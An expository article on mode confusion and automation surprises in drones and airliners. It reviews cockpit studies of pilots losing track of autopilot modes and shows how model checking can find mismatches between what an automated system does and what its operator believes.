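# Mode confusion and automation surprises when robot autonomy shifts during a mission

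## What modes, authority and autonomy shifts are

Mode confusion occurs when a machine is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. Psychologists first described the resulting errors in people using word processors and other simple devices. It became a safety concern in airliners in the 1990s, by which time their autopilots had a great many modes. It now also affects robots and uncrewed vehicles, because many of them can change how much they do by themselves during a mission. A drone may fly under direct stick control, then follow a stored route, and then turn for home because its radio link has dropped. An operator who misses one of these changes will keep giving commands that suited the previous mode.

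Designers accept this risk because switching modes can improve performance. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) report in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* that operators who could switch a robot between manual and autonomous driving navigated better than operators with a single mode.

### A drone with three modes

One example is a small multicopter that photographs farmland for a map. The operator stands at the edge of the field with a remote control, and an assistant sits at a laptop (the ground station) that can also send the drone commands. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, lists Position, Mission and Return among the modes the operator can choose. In Position mode, the sticks accelerate the drone over the ground, and when the operator lets go, it brakes and holds its place against the wind. In Mission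 mode, it flies a plan that someone has uploaded. In Return mode, it climbs to a safe height, flies by itself to its home point or another safe place, and lands.

A mode is a machine setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input or event. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines it more briefly as the system's manner of behavior. In Position mode, pushing the pitch stick forward moves the drone forward. On ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the same push has no effect during a planned route because the autopilot ignores the roll, pitch and throttle sticks (ArduPilot, *Auto Mode*). On PX4, a quick stick movement during a mission switches the drone to Position mode by default (PX4, *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*). Moving the stick by half its travel in about half a second is enough, but holding it off-center does not trigger the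 switch.

All but the simplest machines are in several modes at once. Degani and colleagues point out that each component can be in only one of its own modes at a time, so the status of the whole machine is a vector listing every component's active mode. For the survey drone, part of that vector might be (Mission, camera triggering), and the camera's mode affects how the drone flies. If the operator pauses the route and later resumes it, PX4 normally sends the drone on toward the waypoint it was heading for. But if the camera was taking pictures when the route was paused, the drone flies back to the last waypoint it passed and repeats the leg, so that the map has no gap. The same command in the same flight mode can therefore send the drone in opposite directions, depending on what the camera was doing.

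### Level of autonomy and authority

The level of autonomy is how much the robot decides and does without the operator. Chiou and colleagues describe a range from pure teleoperation, in which the human has complete control, to full autonomy, in which the robot controls every capability. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* gives the usual definition as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention, but it also distinguishes six forms of autonomy, so a single scale is a simplification. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, instead define a level by the roles that the robot performs. This definition suits the drone rather well. Position mode is low on any scale, yet the autopilot still levels and brakes the drone. Mission and Return are both high and nearly equal, but switching from Mission to Return makes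 the drone stop mapping and fly home.

Authority is the right to have the vehicle, or one of its functions, carry out one's commands at a given moment. Chiou and colleagues treat the robot's hardware as a resource that both the human operator and the control software can have rights to control. These rights can be divided between them. During an ArduPilot mission, the autopilot steers the route, but the operator can still use the yaw stick to turn the drone's nose, and with it a camera fixed to the frame. The autopilot tries to take back control of the heading when the drone passes the next waypoint. PX4 has an optional version in which the drone keeps the new heading after the operator releases the stick. Someone used to one autopilot could easily misjudge the other.

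An autonomy shift is any change during a mission in the level of autonomy or in who holds authority. A small one occurs when ArduPilot takes back control of the heading at a waypoint, while the flight mode stays Auto.

### Who or what can start a shift

On the survey drone a shift can come from any of these:

- The operator, who moves the mode switch or, on PX4, the sticks.
- A second operator, here the assistant at the ground station.
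- The onboard software, when one of its rules applies. PX4's Takeoff mode, for example, ends by switching to Hold, in which the drone hovers on the spot.
- A fault. A drone that has lost a motor may be unable to turn. If it cannot reach the heading it needs before resuming a photo run, PX4 abandons the mission and switches to Return.
- A lost link, meaning the loss of the radio connection through which the operator commands the drone. It then does what someone configured beforehand, such as hovering or returning.

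Faults and lost links usually work through a failsafe, a behavior that the vehicle starts by itself when it detects a fault or limit.

Commands from these sources can conflict. According to UAXTech's *Flight Modes*, a drone maker's manual, a mode command takes effect at once, whether it comes from the remote control, the ground station or a failsafe, as long as the drone meets the requirements of the new mode. The drone always attempts the most recent command. As a result, if the assistant sends the drone home from the laptop, the switch on the operator's remote control still points to the mode the operator last chose.

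### What the operator has to know

An operator should know at any moment what the vehicle is doing, who or what decided it, and whose command would prevail. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected similar questions that airline crews raise when describing incidents, including "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

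Suppose the survey drone breaks off its route and climbs, and the mode annunciator, the part of the display that names the active mode, reads "Return". The operator can tell what the drone is doing, but not whether someone knocked the switch, the assistant detected approaching rain or a failsafe stepped in. The cause affects whose command will prevail. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)*, moving the sticks gives control back to the pilot by default, unless the active failsafe state prevents it. Two drones flying the same path home, with the same word on the display, can therefore respond differently to the same stick movement. In the terms of Degani and colleagues, the failsafe state is another active mode, and an annunciator that names only the flight mode leaves it out.

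Hovering can mislead an operator in the same way. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that most failsafes first make the drone hover for a set time so that the user can notice and intervene. Switching modes during that pause will usually override the failsafe, but moving the sticks will not. Because moving the sticks works in an ordinary mission, an operator may try it here, knowing what the drone is doing but wrong about who holds authority.

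### Supervisory control and mixed initiative

The operator pilots the robot in Position mode but moves to supervisory control in Mission mode, directing the robot while it does the moment-to-moment work. If the level of autonomy can change during the mission, someone or something must have the authority to change it. Hardin and Goodrich distinguish adjustable autonomy, in which only the supervisor sets the level, from adaptive autonomy, in which only the robot does. In mixed-initiative control, both can change it.

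They compared these arrangements in a simulated wilderness search, with 200 robotic searchers looking for five missing people and items from their backpacks. Finding an item was a reason to search the area around it more closely. With adjustable autonomy, the supervisor had to order the closer search. With adaptive autonomy, a group of searchers began it once the supervisor had classified the item as genuine. With mixed initiative, it could start either way. Twelve people took part in the first experiment and eighteen in the second, and mixed initiative gave the best overall performance. The metrics covered the search and the supervisor's workload, but not whether the supervisor knew at which level of autonomy a given searcher was working.

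Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, define mixed initiative more strictly, as a way of working together in which humans and robots "opportunistically seize (relinquish) initiative" from or to one another during the mission (quoted by Chiou and colleagues). An initiative is an element of the mission, which can range from controlling movement to choosing goals, and it is mixed only if every team member has the right to take it over.

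This definition excludes many systems that are called mixed-initiative. In one rescue system that Jiang and Arkin surveyed, the robot looked for victims while the operator drove. Jiang and Arkin call this system fixed-initiative because neither could take over the other's task. They also exclude systems in which the operator can interrupt the robot but the robot cannot interrupt the operator. Control of the ArduPilot drone's heading arguably meets their definition, since the operator can take it with the yaw stick and the autopilot takes it back at the next waypoint.

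Jiang and Arkin's taxonomy sorts systems by what the initiative is, when a team member seizes it and how. It divides a mission into goal setting, planning and execution. A system is disjoint if the human and the robot may both control none of these phases, slightly joint if they share one, mostly joint if they share two and significantly joint if they share all three. A reactive system seizes initiative on a direct trigger such as a sensor reading, a deliberative one weighs costs and benefits using what it can infer about the operator, the task and the surroundings, and a hybrid does both. Team members may coordinate the handoff explicitly, such as with a warning, or implicitly, by anticipating each other. Some teams switch between the two, which Jiang and Arkin call adaptive coordination, and some do not coordinate at all.

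A survey drone that hovers for a few seconds on a low battery and then flies home would be classed as slightly joint, reactive and, if the hover counts as a warning, explicitly coordinated. Counting the phases is less strict than the formula suggests. Chiou and colleagues rate their own robot as mostly joint because the operator and the software share navigation and level switching, even though level switching is not one of Jiang and Arkin's phases.

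The survey's findings about handoffs are more important for mode confusion. Most of the systems did not coordinate handoffs, so whichever side took over did so without informing the other. Jiang and Arkin regard the handoff as a point of vulnerability in any team, and cite injuries and deaths in hospitals after errors in passing patients from one staff member to another.

### How operators lose track

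Mode awareness means knowing which mode the machine is in, what it will do in that mode and what would change the mode. An operator may know some of these things but not others. Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to misidentifying the current mode and to difficulty understanding how the machine behaves in it or predicting the result of the next transition.

Suppose the operator has paused the route and is flying the drone by stick along a row of trees. The assistant, thinking the pause is over, resumes the route from the laptop. Mode confusion begins at that moment. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) defines it as the system being in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. The operator may not notice yet, because the route happens to follow the same trees and the drone moves the way the operator is pushing the stick.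 Then the operator releases the stick to stop the drone. This is a mode error, an action that fits the assumed mode but not the actual one. In Position mode the drone would brake, but an autopilot that ignores the sticks during a mission keeps flying the route. The operator then discovers that the drone has not stopped. This is an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect.

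*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, calls mode error a breakdown of human and machine together. It requires both a user who has lost track of the current mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes, so it would be unfair to blame the operator alone.

Confusion can also lead to surprise without a mode error. If the operator had kept pushing the stick forward, the drone would have surprised them by turning at the next waypoint. A glance at the annunciator could have ended the confusion before an error or a surprise occurred. A mode error presupposes confusion but can also worsen it, and Woods and Sarter list mode errors among the triggers of a mismatch between what a crew believes and what the automation is doing. Surprise does not require confusion about the mode. An operator who resumes a photo run and watches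 the drone head back the way it came may know that it is in Mission mode and have missed only the rule about cameras.

Researchers define these terms differently. Rushby and colleagues class mode confusions as a type of automation surprise. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, complain that "automation surprise" is ill-defined and that people sometimes use it for the errors themselves. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, formally model mode confusion as any automation surprise that bears on safety. They reason that if two behaviors differ, the machine must have been in two different modes. The drone that retraces its leg would therefore count as mode confusion if the difference in behavior mattered to safety.

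It is useful to distinguish confusion from surprise because a long time can pass between them. In an example from Bredereke and Lankenau, the user's picture of the machine becomes wrong at the second input, but the user can see a difference only after the fourth. Andre and Degani describe a longer interval, from Degani's own driving. He had set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour on a wet night, then pressed the gas pedal to go 60 when the traffic sped up. About ten miles later he took his exit, having forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had no indicator to show it. He let the car slow down on the ramp. Just below 40, the cruise control came back in and the car surged into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

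Pilots, too, tend to discover such a mismatch late. Woods and Sarter report that crews generally noticed it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have leveled off, rather than from their displays. By then there might be too little time to recover.

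## What cockpit studies found about pilots losing track of modes

Much of the evidence on mode confusion comes from airliners. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report on the Boeing 737-300, describes two places where a pilot can instruct the flight management system, which plans the flight and steers the aircraft. On the mode control panel, the pilot dials in a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and presses a button for the mode that will achieve it. On a keyboard with a small screen, the pilot types in a whole route with its altitudes and speeds, then engages the lateral and vertical navigation modes, which follow the route target by target.

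Separate modes govern pitch, roll and engine thrust, so the mode annunciator shows several at once. The system also switches some modes without a command from the pilot. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from the climb mode to one that holds the altitude. If the pilot has ordered too steep a climb in Vertical Speed mode, the system switches to Level Change mode to keep the airspeed safe.

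A single entry can also change several things at once. On the Airbus A320, dialing in a lower altitude could put the aircraft into Open Descent mode if it was within 200 feet of its previous target. The engines then went to idle, the aircraft held its speed by pitching down, and the automation ignored any altitude limits stored in the route. Sarter and Woods describe this as a contributor to the crash of an A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. They infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to its earlier target, and so had no reason to expect the altitude knob to change the mode. The crew discovered the mode change only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

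### What pilots reported

An earlier survey by Earl Wiener found that about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still surprised by its automation. About 20 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. To learn what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Because so few replied, the answers are better evidence of the kinds of trouble pilots had than of how common each kind was.

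Vertical navigation caused the most trouble. In 38 reports, pilots said they could not follow how the computer calculated a descent or were surprised by what it did. Another 28 reports described mode changes that no one had commanded. But 54 reports had little to do with mode awareness. In these, the computer rejected what pilots typed, largely because the airline was flying with three slightly different versions of the software.

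In one reported case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not correct the cruise altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, vertical navigation was engaged but the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the crew started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. Reading the mode annunciator correctly would not have prevented this, because the crew were mistaken about what the mode would do with the data it had.

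Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 across fifteen simulator sessions. Trouble with basic tasks such as entering data mostly disappeared after the early sessions. In later sessions, the crews' errors and questions showed gaps in their understanding of how the modes worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to use that knowledge when the crew had to abort a takeoff.

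### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then ran an experiment in which twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods filled the flight with events that the earlier survey and training sessions had shown to cause trouble, and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

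Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had difficulty with routine work, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about what the automation would do next or how to stop it.

| What the pilot had to do | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the automatic throttle |
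| Predict the two main throttle annunciations during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Explain how to leave the approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The aborted takeoff shows why this knowledge is important. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still driving the engines toward takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, they advance again while the pilot is trying to stop on the runway. One of the four pilots who gave the right answer thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

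Most of these failures were wrong answers to questions that Sarter and Woods had chosen because the topics were known to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how often pilots make mistakes on an ordinary flight. The pilots also made errors with the controls. Eleven times, a pilot entered a new target but never engaged a mode to reach it. Five of the six trainees made nine of these errors between them, and two of the fourteen experienced pilots made one each. Experience helped less with the approach mode. Three trainees and five experienced pilots engaged it without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

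Several pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can go for years without discovering such gaps, because they rely on a few familiar methods and rarely meet situations that would expose them. If so, surveys that ask pilots how well they understand their automation will underestimate the problem.

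### From a wrong action to a missed change

Sarter and Woods concluded that the existing idea of mode error was too narrow because it came from devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user acted. An airliner's automation can change modes when it reaches a target or a safety limit, and can then fly for a long time without further input. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can therefore make an error of omission by failing to step in. To avoid this, the pilot has to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

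Their own data partly support this. Pilots were poor at predicting annunciations, as one would expect if tracking the machine is the difficult part. But in the eleven cases where a pilot forgot to engage a mode, the automation had not changed anything by itself. The pilot mistakenly thought they had given the instruction. The older kind of mode error evidently persisted alongside the newer kind.

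### Whether pilots look at the annunciator

Researchers can use eye tracking to check whether pilots look at the display that announces mode changes. In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) reviewed eye-tracking research on airline pilots and found only two studies that had compared the timing of pilots' glances with the timing of mode changes.

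In a study that Mumaw and other researchers published in 2000, twenty pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers counted how often a pilot failed to look at the new mode within 20 seconds of a change. Pilots failed to look after 34 percent of the changes they made by hand, 31 percent of the expected changes made by the automation, and 40 percent of its less expected changes. They were thus only slightly more likely to miss the less expected changes, for which they most needed the display.

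Even when pilots looked at the annunciator, they often did not respond to a wrong mode. Three times during each flight, the experimenters made the annunciator show a mode that was wrong for that phase of the flight for several minutes. Pilots looked at the wrong mode on 31 occasions but called it out as an error only once. In another part of the flight, the experimenters put the aircraft into a cruise mode in which it would not begin its descent automatically. Only four of the twenty pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. At least nine of the others had looked at the annunciator and left the mode as it was. Mumaw and colleagues point out that pilots may have failed to take in what they saw, or may have read the mode correctly without understanding what it implied.

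Björklund and colleagues published the second study in 2006. Six crews each flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, under a policy that required them to check every mode change on the annunciator and then call it out. The crews made 146 callouts during flights with 521 mode changes. The pilot had looked at the annunciator first in only 32 of those callouts. Pilots did not look at the annunciator within 20 seconds after 40 percent of the 418 mode changes with eye-tracking data.

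A pilot who has just pressed a button may know the new mode without looking, so a missing glance does not prove a lack of awareness. The 114 cases in which pilots announced a mode before checking it are more worrying. They presumably called out the mode they expected, which gives the other pilot no protection if the automation has done something else. The two studies agree closely, although both were small and took place in simulators.

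### Surprises on ordinary flights

Simulator studies can show how pilots lose track of modes, but other evidence is needed to show how often it matters. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three automation surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker (2017) report in *Models of Automation Surprise* that the median pilot in the same survey flew 28 flights a month, which makes the rate roughly one surprise per hundred flights. About 90 percent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one led to damage. The survey covered only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, so it missed any modes that a crew misread without finding out.

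Incident reports cover the more serious cases. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of flight crew reports for airline incidents from 2012 that involved automation. Of the 558 they found, 234 described a surprise. In 64 percent of the surprises, the aircraft had substantially changed its speed or position before the crew noticed anything wrong. When the aircraft strayed sideways from its route, air traffic controllers noticed first in 63 percent of cases. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change their instructions.

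Trippe and Mauro classed only ten of the 234 reports as unexpected mode changes. This probably understates the role of modes, because they classified each report by what had surprised the crew. If an unnoticed mode change made the aircraft miss its altitude, the report would count as an altitude deviation. Still, in analyzing what led up to each surprise, they gave less weight to machines acting by themselves than Sarter and Woods did. They identified a trigger in 213 cases, and 66 percent of these involved a pilot's error in operating the automation. In about half of those, the pilot was trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control.

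In 55 percent of the automation surprises where Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after, the crew recovered with some automation still engaged.

The same research group also tested whether pilots could explain such events. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analyzed 178 airline pilots' explanations of situations in which working automation had surprised a crew. In the easiest situation, an aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway, as it might have done under manual control, and 83 percent of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In another, 49 percent did so for an aircraft that kept climbing after the pilot had selected a lower altitude, because it had already entered the mode that captures the previously selected altitude. Just 21 percent did so for a descent that missed its altitude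 limits because of calculations hidden inside the computer.

Flying experience made no measurable difference to the scores, even though the captains averaged nearly 11,000 flight hours and the first officers about 2,400. This fits Sarter and Woods's explanation for hidden gaps in pilots' knowledge. If the automation does not show why it did something, pilots can meet the same surprise repeatedly and learn little from it. The finding suggests that pilots will not simply pick up the missing knowledge on the job.

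### Whether "loss of mode awareness" explains anything

Some researchers object to the way investigators use such findings. Suppose an aircraft descends too fast, the crew does not react, and the accident report concludes that they had lost mode awareness. If the only evidence for this conclusion is that the crew did not react, the term renames the outcome without explaining it. It also makes the accident sound like a failing inside the pilot's head. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) raise this kind of objection in *Human factors and folk models*.

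Saying that the crews lacked mode awareness would explain little about the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) recall in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that software unknown to the pilots pushed the nose down, and that the manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training. Decisions about design and training are the more useful explanation, because the crews could not have tracked software that no one had told them existed.

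Sarter and Woods had anticipated part of this objection. In 1993 they called situation awareness, which they treat as including mode awareness, just a label for a variety of mental activities. They thought it more useful to study those activities than to search for the right definition. Examples include directing attention and working out in advance what the automation will do. Their experiment also avoids the circular reasoning, because a pilot who cannot say which annunciation comes next has shown a gap in knowledge even if nothing goes wrong on the flight. Researchers can measure such gaps first and then ask whether they lead to errors.

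De Boer and Dekker used their survey to test two rival explanations. One is that pilots trust the automation too much, stop paying attention and so lose awareness of the situation. The other is that pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and revise that understanding once the mismatch becomes too large. They reasoned that if the first explanation were right, a surprise would sharply reduce trust, and pilots would usually learn of the problem from an alarm or a colleague. But 59 percent of the pilots who described a surprise reported no loss of trust, and 89 percent had discovered the problem themselves. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the second explanation fits better.

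The test is weaker than it looks because the questionnaire asked pilots to recall a moment when they had wondered what the automation was doing, which favors surprises they discovered themselves. The evidence on causes is also ambiguous. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 percent of cases, but De Boer and Dekker counted these as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems rarely fail. Their interpretation may well be right, but the pilots did not report it.

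A better answer to the objection is to replace the label with a specific mechanism where possible. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews, whose members are supposed to divide the work between flying and monitoring. According to Mumaw and colleagues' account of the study, both pilots looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display when the autopilot was on, and did the reverse when it was off. Two pilots can therefore each monitor carefully and still leave the same instrument unwatched, which is a more specific explanation than the "inadequate" monitoring often cited in accident reports. An airline can act on it by dividing the instruments between the pilots, whereas it can do much less with a conclusion that the crew lost awareness.

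### What carries over to remote vehicles

Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. None of these conditions requires the operator to be on board, so a survey drone that breaks off its route and flies home can meet all three.

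The findings about pilots' knowledge of their automation probably transfer best to robot operators. Sarter and Woods used a simulator without motion or an outside view because they judged that neither was essential to what they were studying. Their pilots worked from instruments alone, much as the operator of a distant vehicle does. Airline pilots also train for years, yet many could not explain what their automation had done. A drone operator with a few days of training is unlikely to understand equally complex automation any better, though a small drone may have much less automation to understand.

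Findings about how crews discover a problem transfer less well to remote operation. Most of the crews in Trippe and Mauro's reports discovered the problem from the aircraft's behavior, and people on board can feel a turn or an unexpected descent and hear the engines change. A remote operator has to see the change on a screen or, if the vehicle is close enough, in the sky. Airliners also usually have a second pilot and a controller watching on radar, who sometimes catch what the first pilot missed. An operator working alone could therefore discover the same mode change later than an airline crew, although none of these cockpit studies measured the difference.

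The cockpit figures should not be applied to robot operators. The rate of three surprises a year depends on how airline pilots fly, their training and the reliability of their aircraft. The eye-tracking figures come from pilots who had only one aircraft to watch and still failed to look at 30 to 40 percent of mode changes within 20 seconds. Someone supervising several vehicles has more annunciators to check in the same time, but we can't estimate from the cockpit studies how many more changes that person would miss.

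## Comparing what the machine does with what the operator believes

Simulator studies can reveal mode confusion only in the situations that researchers think to try. Designers can also look for it by writing down what the machine does and what the operator believes it does, then having a computer search for events that make the two differ. They can do this before anyone has operated the vehicle.

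Both descriptions are state machines, which list the states a system can be in (here mostly its modes) and the events that move it between them. Engineers already describe much control software this way. To model the operator's beliefs, Rushby and colleagues rely on cognitive studies suggesting that people's mental models of how a device behaves also fit this form and tend to be fairly simple.

### A drone that sometimes ignores the stick

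Suppose a drone has three modes: Manual, Mission and Return. The operator has a Mission button, a Return button and a stick. Moving the stick normally puts the drone in Manual. When the battery runs low, the drone switches to Return by itself. During this return it ignores the stick, but the Mission button still works. The operator knows that a low battery sends the drone home, but thinks the stick can interrupt any return. Real failsafe rules are more complicated, but this example is enough to show the method.

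The drone has four states, because a return that the operator ordered and a return that the battery triggered respond differently to the stick, but the operator's model has only three. Before comparing them, the analyst has to decide which states correspond. Both kinds of return correspond to the operator's single Return, since the difference between them is harmless until someone moves the stick. If the analyst also required the reason for the return to match, they would find a mismatch on every flight with a low battery, even when nobody touched the stick.

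Each row of the table below starts with a pair of states, first the drone's actual state and then the state the operator believes it is in. The other columns give the pair after each event.

| Actual / believed | Mission button | Return button | Battery low | Stick moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual / Manual | Mission / Mission | Return (ordered) / Return | Return (battery) / Return | Manual / Manual |
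| Mission / Mission | Mission / Mission | Return (ordered) / Return | Return (battery) / Return | Manual / Manual |
| Return (ordered) / Return | Mission / Mission | Return (ordered) / Return | Return (battery) / Return | Manual / Manual |
| Return (battery) / Return | Mission / Mission | Return (battery) / Return | Return (battery) / Return | **Return (battery) / Manual** |

A program can fill in this table by starting with both sides in Manual, trying each of the four events, and recording any new pair. It then repeats this for each new pair. Because the next pair depends only on the current pair and the event, the program needs to examine each pair only once, and the table's 16 cells cover flights of any length.

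Fifteen of the cells match. In the last one, the operator believes the drone is in Manual while it is still returning. If the program tries shorter sequences first, the first mismatch it finds comes from the shortest sequence that leads to the fault. In that sequence, the battery runs low and then the operator moves the stick. After the first event, the drone is in Return and the operator believes it is. After the second, the operator thinks they are steering around a tree, but the drone keeps flying toward it.

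A slightly longer sequence can lead to the same mismatch while the display shows "Return" throughout. The operator presses Return, the battery runs low, and the operator then moves the stick.

### Model checking

Real autopilots have too many states for anyone to fill in such a table by hand, so analysts use model checking to automate the search. The analyst writes both state machines in a formal language and adds an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state. The model checker then explores every reachable state and prints the sequence of events that led to any violation.

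In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this comparison to an incident from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. On the MD-88, a pilot can arm an altitude capture so that a climb stops at a selected altitude. As the aircraft gets close, the autopilot enters a separate mode that levels it off smoothly. Entering this mode disarms the capture, so if the pilot then selects another climb mode, nothing stops the climb. One captain, climbing to 5,000 feet, adjusted the vertical speed a tenth of a second after the autopilot had begun to level off. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

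Rushby assumed the pilot has a simple mental model, in which an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The invariant was that the pilot's model has a capture in force exactly when the autopilot has one armed or is leveling off. The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds. It was the sequence from the simulator, in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

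The search was at least as useful for testing repairs. Leveson and Palmer had analyzed the same incident by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new mismatch. A pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button on the way up would now cancel the capture without expecting to. When he undid that part of the repair, a third mismatch appeared. Pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was leveling off canceled the capture in the pilot's model, but the aircraft leveled off anyway. He then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the program searched all seven remaining states without finding a fault.

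That last result depends on the assumption that the pilot knows the button press did nothing, because Rushby's rule blocks the press in the pilot's model as well as in the autopilot. A pilot who didn't know would still be surprised.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about the capture flip at random. He then added a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, the program found no mismatch after any pilot action. But the eye-tracking studies of airline pilots suggest that it is optimistic to assume a pilot will always check the light.

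These models leave out a great deal. Rushby's has no altitudes or speeds and even allows physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before approaching it. In this kind of search, the extra sequences can cause false alarms but not missed faults. Analysts can test suspicious sequences in a more realistic simulation. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the two methods to look for automation surprises early in design.

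### When knowing the rules is not enough

Teaching the drone operator the missing rule gives the operator's model four states, and every cell of the table then matches. But the rule helps only if the operator notices that the battery has run low. An operator who missed that event, and whose display reads only "Return", still can't predict what the stick will do.

Asaf Degani's framework, Ofan, as Andre and Degani describe it, represents a system as five state machines running side by side: the environment, the human's tasks, the controls, the displays and the machine. An event in one can trigger a change in another. To predict what the machine will do next, the user needs an accurate model of it, awareness of the events that change its state, and a way to keep track of the current state. Andre and Degani require the display to let the user track the current state without having to remember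 what happened earlier.

The framework shows that even full knowledge of how Degani's cruise control worked would not have been enough to predict its surge back to 40 miles per hour on an exit ramp. The system has five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. At level two, the cruise control is on but has no set speed. At level four, it is engaged and the driver is overriding it with the gas pedal. The controls look the same at both levels. When the driver lets the car slow down, it keeps slowing at level two but speeds up again at 40 at level four, and a driver who has forgotten the earlier button press cannot tell which will happen.

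Designers can therefore test an interface without guessing what anyone believes, by checking whether any two states that respond differently look the same to the user. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for faults of this kind in the specification of a system for drivers. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for showing the driver the system's internal state. In another 23, the specification was ambiguous enough that two systems built from it could behave differently. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, instead present a formal procedure that generates the interface and the user manual.

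### Leveson's list of risky design features

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues started from features that had confused operators before. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, give the six categories on her list. Even the four-state drone has an example of each:

| Design feature | Example in the drone |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | "Return" can mean two different states |
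| Inconsistent behavior | The stick interrupts one kind of return but not the other |
| Indirect mode change | A low battery starts a return without a command |
| Lack of feedback | Nothing shows that the stick is disabled |
| Limit on the operator's authority | The drone refuses the stick in order to get home |
| Unintended side effect | Pressing Mission during a low-battery return also makes the stick work again |

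If a machine this small matches all six, the list will flag many features that cause no trouble, including some worth having. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, point out that designers cannot remove indirect mode changes without losing the benefits of automation. Reviewers can therefore use the list to find features to examine, but pilots and human-factors specialists have to judge those features.

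Joshi and colleagues turned several of the categories into automated checks. To find ignored commands, for example, they would have a program try to prove that every operator input visibly changes something. If the proof fails for an input, the system can ignore that command. They also searched for every way into a default mode that pilots never select directly. People familiar with the design had listed 19, and the search found two more.

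The same analysis found a hidden mode, one that changes how the system responds but does not appear on the operator's display. Pressing a certain switch could turn the pilot's mode annunciations off or leave them on, depending partly on a setting that only the copilot's display showed. Joshi and colleagues thought the hidden mode was probably not a significant source of confusion. They had also proved that any two states with different modes produced different annunciations, but the proof did not cover the copilot's setting because their definition of "different modes" left it out.

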